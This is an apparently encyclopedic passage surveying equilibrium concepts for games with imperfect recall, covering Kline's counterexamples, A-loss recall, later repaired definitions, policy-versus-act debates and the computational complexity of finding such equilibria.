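Kline then changes the game so that chance picks the road, with probability 1/2 for each, and turning right after the inland road is worth 2 instead of 4. The traveler still knows at the inn that he is on the coast road and still forgets this by the junction. But he can no longer trace the memory loss to his own choice, so he lacks A-loss recall.

At the inn, driving on and turning left is again worth 3, against 2 for stopping. If he always drives on, he is equally likely to have come by either road when he reaches the junction. Turning left is then worth 3/2 and turning right only 1. Driving on and turning left therefore passes at both information sets, and it is the only sequential equilibrium. Its expected payoff at the start is

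½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 3/2.

If he stopped at the inn and turned right at the junction, he would get 2 on either road. The sequential equilibrium gives him half a unit less on average, so it is not a Nash equilibrium.

In the first version, the traveler made a decision at the start, so the definition applied to the whole journey, and this conflicted with what it required at the inn. When chance moves first, he makes no decision at the start, and each of his remaining decisions concerns only the journey ahead. Kline traces the failure to the difference between sequential equilibrium, which requires a player to maximize for the remainder of the game, and Nash and perfect equilibrium, which require him to maximize for the whole game.

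The better strategy, stopping and turning right, is also the only perfect equilibrium in the altered game. Both relationships fail here because that strategy is not a sequential equilibrium. At the inn, the traveler would want to drive on and turn left instead.

Kline is less precise in his concluding section than in these examples. He writes that both failures may occur when a player's forgetfulness does not satisfy A-loss recall, but in the first version the player has A-loss recall and his perfect equilibrium is still not sequential. The note's theorem gives only sufficient conditions for perfect equilibria to be sequential, whereas the 2002 result also has a converse. The note therefore does not prove that occurrence memory is the weakest condition that would keep them sequential.

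### One player or a team of agents

Even with occurrence memory, an action-optimal strategy may not be planning-optimal. The player in Example 3 has occurrence memory, and therefore A-loss recall, yet his inferior plan of L and l is action-optimal. A-loss recall prevents this only if the player can reconsider his whole remaining plan.

Selten's agent normal form assigns a separate agent to each of a player's information sets, somewhat like Strotz's series of selves. Each agent shares the player's payoffs but chooses independently. When players have perfect recall, the perfect equilibria of this game match those of the original game.

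The 1994 Virginia Tech dissertation *Perfect recall and the informational contents of strategies in extensive games* proves the converse, that if a player lacks perfect recall, some payoffs make the two sets of perfect equilibria differ. Neither A-loss recall, a condition the dissertation also derives, nor occurrence memory is enough to make the two sets equal for all payoffs.

In Example 3, L and l is a perfect equilibrium when a separate agent makes each choice. Even if the other agent makes rare mistakes, an agent who deviates alone gets close to 0 instead of close to 1. But a single player who faces the same rare mistakes chooses R and r, because he can plan both choices together.

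Knowing what the first agent is doing would not help the second, because when both follow L and l, the second can already infer from the equilibrium that the first chose L. The dissertation concludes from cases like this that, in general, perfect recall involves more than effectively knowing what happened earlier.

### A-loss recall in computation

Computer scientists now use A-loss recall to separate easy problems from hard ones. Programs for large games such as poker often work on a simplified version in which a player forgets less important details. But finding the best strategy for a player with imperfect recall is NP-hard even without absentmindedness, so no known method is efficient in every case. With A-loss recall, a single player's problem can be solved efficiently. Before their own work, Gimbert and colleagues knew of no larger class of imperfect recall with an efficient solution,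 and they extend this class by rearranging game trees.

In one of their examples, Alice and Bob form a team, which the tree represents as a single player. Someone rolls a fair die with faces 0, 1 and 2, then Alice chooses a side of her coin, and Bob a side of his. They win if the sides match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Alice learns only whether the roll was a 2, and Bob sees neither the die nor Alice's coin. The team therefore learns whether the roll was a 2 and then forgets it, which violates A-loss recall.

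Since Bob knows nothing when he chooses, his move could come before the roll. In the rearranged tree, the team chooses Bob's side, the die is rolled, and then the team chooses Alice's side without remembering Bob's. The team now forgets only its own action, so it has A-loss recall. The probability of each outcome is a product of the same factors in either order, so every strategy keeps its expected payoff.

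Gimbert and colleagues prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent with A-loss recall, though reordering moves is not always enough to produce it. The equivalent game may be exponentially larger, so the conversion does not make hard problems easy. Adding an opponent can also make the problem hard again, since computing the highest payoff that a player with A-loss recall can guarantee himself is NP-hard in two-player zero-sum games, even if the opponent has perfect recall.

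## After Kline: repaired definitions, and policies versus acts (2009 to 2026)

Kline took the definition of sequential equilibrium for players who never forget and applied it unchanged to players who do. Hillas and Kvasov think this definition is wrong for forgetful players. Selten limited his definition of perfect equilibrium to games with perfect recall, and the economists David Kreps and Robert Wilson did the same when they introduced sequential equilibrium in 1982, although both definitions make sense without perfect recall. Hillas and Kvasov believe all three did so on purpose, knowing the definitions would be wrong for games without it. On this view, the failures Kline found are faults in the definition.

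Halpern and Pass (2022), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, attribute the problem to the changes of plan that the standard definition permits. Their example comes from Piccione and Rubinstein, but the same problem arises in Kline's altered game, in which chance picks the traveler's road. The traveler's best plan, to stop and turn right, is worth 2 on either road, but at the inn the definition lets him switch to driving on and turning left, for a payoff of 3.

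He makes this switch only if he is at the inn. If chance had sent him inland, he would still follow the old plan and turn right. So he turns left at the junction after the coast road and right after the inland road, although he cannot tell the two cases apart. No strategy in the game allows this combination. The combination would be worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 2 = 5/2, while his best available strategy is worth 2.

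In Halpern and Pass's example, the player sees whether chance has moved left or right, and can then stop and get 2, or go on. If he goes on, he forgets what he saw and must guess it. After a left move, a correct guess gives him 3 and a wrong one −6. After a right move, a correct guess gives him 4 and a wrong one −2. His best plan is to stop after left, and to go on after right and guess "right", for an average of 3. But after left he would rather go on and guess "left", and no single rule for guessing suits both cases, so the game has no sequential equilibrium in the standard sense. If the player could switch plans and remember the switch, he would know more when he guessed than the game tree allows.

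### A plan that respects what the player forgets

Halpern and Pass imagine a player who commits himself to a strategy at the start but picks one that remains best wherever play may lead. When he considers a change from an information set u onward, he may change his moves only at u and at information sets that can be reached only through u. The inland road reaches the junction without passing the inn, so at the inn the traveler can reconsider only whether to stop. Driving on would bring him 0 because he will turn right later, so he stops.

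This restriction alone still allows driving on and turning left, which is worth only 3/2, because the traveler gains nothing by changing just one of the two moves. Halpern and Pass therefore also let the player change his moves at several information sets together, and they compare expected payoffs given that he reaches at least one of those sets. The traveler always reaches the inn or the junction, so for this pair the comparison covers the whole game. Stopping and turning right has the highest expected payoff, so it becomes the only sequential equilibrium.

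With this definition, every perfect equilibrium is sequential and every sequential equilibrium is Nash in all finite games, however forgetful the players are, so the two failures Kline found disappear. In his first version, where the traveler picks his own road, no standard sequential equilibrium exists. Under the new definition there is one, in which he goes inland, turns right, and would stop at the inn if he ever came to it. A player's memory does affect which changes of plan he may consider.

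Halpern and Pass need a larger class of strategies to guarantee that an equilibrium exists. A player may randomize at the start among behavior strategies, remember which one he drew, and randomize again during play as that strategy prescribes. Without these strategies, some games with several forgetful players have no Nash equilibrium, and so no sequential equilibrium of the new kind either.

When no player is absentminded, Hillas and Kvasov reach the same equilibria by a slightly different method. They too let a player change several moves at once, and they show why with a game in which one player can take a payoff of 2 or let a forgetful partner move. The partner then makes two moves, as in Piccione and Rubinstein's Example 3. One matching pair gives each player 4, another gives each player 1, and a mismatch gives them both 0. If the partner plans the pair worth 1, the first player takes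 the 2, and checking one move at a time cannot rule this plan out.

Hillas and Kvasov also redefine beliefs. A player's belief about where he is may not be enough, because he may also need to know what another player's plan was and what that player will do next. They therefore give him beliefs about the strategies in use, and these beliefs can depend on his own strategy.

For the absentminded driver, Halpern and Pass replace the probability of being at an intersection with the probability of reaching it. These probabilities need not add up to one. Under the best plan, which is to continue with probability 2/3, the driver reaches the first intersection with probability 1 and the second with probability 2/3. A driver who changes his rule on entering the information set changes it from the first intersection onward, so the same plan remains best.

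Halpern and Pass can also explain Piccione and Rubinstein's different answer. Suppose the driver has a small chance at each intersection of getting a single opportunity to rethink, and he remembers having had it. This is a new game with an extra information set. As the chance of rethinking shrinks towards zero, the best plan made at the bar approaches continuing with probability 2/3 ordinarily and 1/3 after an opportunity to rethink. Piccione and Rubinstein's driver also wanted to switch to 1/3, but here the driver planned the switch from the start, so he is not inconsistent.

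The two repairs disagree about some absentminded players, and neither is obviously wrong. Suppose a player at a fork can go left for 2 or go right. Going right takes him to a place he recognizes, where he can take 1 or carry on to a second fork that he cannot tell from the first. At the second fork, left pays 0 and right pays 1.5. He plans to go left at forks, yet he finds himself at the place he recognizes. Halpern and Pass treat his arrival there as a slip. He still expects to go left at the next fork, which would pay 0, so he should take the 1. Hillas and Kvasov have him infer that he must be following a strategy of going right, so he should carry on for 1.5.

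### Letting each self change only its own move

Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, instead let a player change only his present move, as Aumann and colleagues do. They use this restriction and frequency beliefs to define four equilibrium notions, including versions of Nash, sequential and perfect equilibrium. Every finite game has an equilibrium of each kind in behavior strategies. The notions form a strict hierarchy in which every perfect equilibrium of the new kind is sequential and every sequential one is Nash, but not conversely.

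They illustrate this with an absentminded driver who is fleeing from a policeman. He waits either at the first exit or on the highway beyond the second, where a camera would catch her. If she continues with probability p and he waits at the first exit with probability q, she escapes with probability

p²q + (1 − p)(1 − q).

This curve bends upward in p, so she always does at least as well by never randomizing. But if she never randomizes, he can predict her move and wait in the right place, so the game has no Nash equilibrium in behavior strategies. When she can change only one move at a time, there is an equilibrium at p ≈ 0.62 and q ≈ 0.45.

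Her equilibrium strategy lets her escape with probability 0.38, the lowest that any p gives against the policeman's q. Always exiting would raise this to 0.55. She keeps to the equilibrium strategy only because she cannot change both moves together. In Kline's altered game, the one-move test likewise accepts a worse plan, driving on and turning left, along with the better one. Lambert and colleagues describe their approach as one extreme, suited to players who have no control over their later moves, and acknowledge that it is less relevant when players have more control.

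*Bargaining with Absentmindedness* applies a version of this approach to negotiation. A proposer makes offers until a deadline, and a respondent accepts or refuses each one without knowing how many rounds remain. They prefer different deals, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. A respondent with perfect recall would accept any offer at the deadline, so the proposer would get her preferred deal at once. An absentminded respondent can credibly refuse the last offer because he does not know it is the last.

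When both are patient, this makes two further equilibria possible. In one, the proposer immediately offers the respondent's preferred deal. In the other, she repeats her own preferred offer until the final round, when she sometimes offers his instead, and he accepts her preferred offer with a fixed probability each time. The probability of immediate agreement in this second equilibrium equals her payoff from his preferred deal divided by her payoff from her own. If these payoffs are 1 and 2, half of all negotiations run past the first round, and some end without a deal. The respondent need not literally forget anything, and might be a committee that knows the date but has a mandate that takes no account of it.

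### Choosing a policy and carrying it out

The committee's mandate is a policy because it fixes in advance what to do whenever a certain kind of offer arrives. Wei Dai (2009) argues that the driver should choose in the same way, in a LessWrong post titled *The Absent-Minded Driver* after the paper by Aumann and colleagues. Under updateless decision theory, an agent finds the policy that is best as judged from the start and then does what it prescribes, without revising the choice based on where the agent now seems to be. Dai notes that in problems like the driver's, this is essentially planning optimality.

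Dai writes the problem as a short program that calls the driver's decision procedure twice, each time with a fresh random input. The payoff depends on which call, if either, is the first to return "exit". The procedure calculates that its average payoff is highest when it returns "exit" for one third of the possible inputs. This calculation doesn't require identifying which of the two calls is running.

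Dai finds action-optimality needlessly complicated by comparison. It requires a probability of being at each intersection, inferior strategies can satisfy it, and no strategy satisfies it when the driver cannot randomize. Dai asks why the driver should not simply remember the best plan, or work it out again at each intersection, and follow it. Dai observes that Aumann and colleagues never argue against this.

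The discussion below the post contains another error, in which the driver chooses p to maximize the payoff he expects at an average intersection, (8p − 6p²)/(1 + p). This gives p ≈ 0.53 because trips that reach both intersections are counted twice, although the driver receives only one payoff. One participant replies that spotting such errors is not the hard part. Updateless decision theory gives the right answer without using the probability of being at the first intersection, but a theory of what the driver should believe should give that probability some role.

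Aumann and colleagues are right that a driver at one intersection cannot settle what he will do at the other. Dai's driver does not need to, because he does his part in the best plan and relies on reasoning the same way next time. If he can randomize, both sides endorse continuing with probability 2/3. If he cannot, the best plan is to continue at both intersections, and a driver who chooses by policy has to pass up the apparent gain from exiting when he reaches one.

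A player who forgets his plan also cannot always work it out again. Halpern and Pass alter their guessing game so that the payoff is always 3 for a correct guess and −6 for a wrong one. Two plans are now equally good, each worth 5/2: go on only after left and guess left, or go on only after right and guess right. A player who remembers the game but not which plan he chose will not know which way to guess, and a blind guess is worth −3/2 on average. He might prudently stop in both cases and accept 2.

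He could avoid this loss with a fixed tie-breaking rule if he applied it the same way every time. A deterministic program would do so, but a person might not. Dai suspects that Aumann and colleagues were thinking about humans rather than an AI, which could modify itself to use any decision theory.

### Changing one visit or every visit

*The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) studies two kinds of equilibrium that differ in what a deviation changes. In a causal deviation, the player changes his move only on the present visit to an information set, since his choice now does not cause his choices on other visits. In an evidential deviation, he changes it on every visit to that set, past and future, since choosing this way now is evidence that he always does so there. In both cases, his moves at other information sets stay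 fixed.

Each kind of deviation is paired with its own system of beliefs. Causal equilibrium uses frequency beliefs, so it is the same test as action-optimality. Evidential equilibrium uses Piccione and Rubinstein's Z-consistent beliefs, which weight each trip by its ordinary probability however often it passes through the information set. Tewolde and colleagues call these two systems "generalized thirding" and "generalized double halving", after the rival answers to the Sleeping Beauty problem, another puzzle about forgetting.

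The driver reaches an intersection on every trip, so an evidential driver who considers a new probability q of continuing gives the three possible trips probabilities 1 − q, q(1 − q) and q². The new rule is worth 4q − 3q² to him, as it was at the bar, and 2/3 is again best. He recalculates the probabilities of the trips when he considers a new rule, whereas Piccione and Rubinstein's driver kept his old belief about where he was.

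Every planning-optimal strategy is an evidential equilibrium, because no change can improve it, including a change at a single information set. Every evidential equilibrium is also a causal equilibrium, because if no change at an information set helps, no small change there helps, and to first order, making a small change on every visit has the same effect as making it on only one visit.

The causal and evidential tests give different results for the driver who gets 1, 0 or 2. His three action-optimal strategies, p = 0, 1/4 and 1, are all causal equilibria. The evidential test rejects p = 0, because a driver who deviates from the plan to exit would continue both times and get 2 instead of 1. It also rejects p = 1/4, which leaves only p = 1.

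*Imperfect-Recall Games* points out that evidential equilibrium coincides with planning optimality when a player has only one information set. Evidential equilibrium coincides with causal equilibrium when nobody is absentminded, because no path passes through the same information set twice. In Kline's altered game, the same three strategies therefore pass the evidential and causal tests: the best plan, Kline's sequential equilibrium, and a mixture in which the traveler stops with probability 1/3 and turns right with probability 1/3.

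| Test | What the player may change | Original driver | Driver who gets 1, 0 or 2 | Kline's altered game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning optimality | The whole strategy, from the start | p = 2/3 | p = 1 | Stop, turn right |
| Time consistency | Everything from here on | p = 4/9 | p = 1 | Drive on, turn left |
| Evidential equilibrium | Every visit to this information set | p = 2/3 | p = 1 | Stop, turn right; drive on, turn left; the mixture |
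| Causal equilibrium | This move only | p = 2/3 | p = 0, 1/4 or 1 | Stop, turn right; drive on, turn left; the mixture |

Kline's results are therefore only loosely parallel to the dispute about policies and acts. Dai differs from Aumann and colleagues on whether to judge a whole policy or a single act. Kline compares maximizing for the whole game with maximizing for the remainder. A player who maximizes for the remainder still chooses a policy, but later and with different beliefs. This gives three standards: the best policy, the best rest of the policy, and the best act. A-loss recall makes the first two agree for a single player, but an inferior policy can still pass the test of single acts.

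### Why settle for an equilibrium?

Solution concepts weaker than the best policy are useful because they can be easier to compute. Finding the best policy is NP-hard even for a player with one information set in a tree three moves deep, and approximating it is hard too. Causal equilibria are easier to find because they are the points where no small permitted change raises the planning payoff to first order. A program can find one to moderate precision by gradient descent, adjusting the probabilities step by step in whichever direction improves the payoff, and the number of steps grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. The same holds for evidential equilibria if the number of actions at each information set is bounded, but probably not in general.

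These guarantees apply to finding some equilibrium. Finding the best causal equilibrium is again NP-hard, because that equilibrium is the planning optimum. A program that started the 1/0/2 driver below p = 1/4 and followed the slope of his expected payoff upward would end with him always exiting, which gives half the best possible payoff. With several players, evidential equilibria may not exist. The fleeing driver and the policeman have one information set each, so an evidential equilibrium of their game would have to be a Nash equilibrium, and the game has none.

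*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested such methods on 61 problems. Some were random, and others modeled AI systems that must forget private information, or AI agents under test that cannot tell a simulation from the real world and do not remember earlier tests. Gurobi, a commercial solver that looks for the true optimum, failed on all but tiny problems. Gradient descent handled much larger ones. Regret matching, a method from poker programs that favors actions in proportion to how much better they would have done so far, was faster still, often by orders of magnitude. It also found strategies at least as good as those from gradient descent, and often better.
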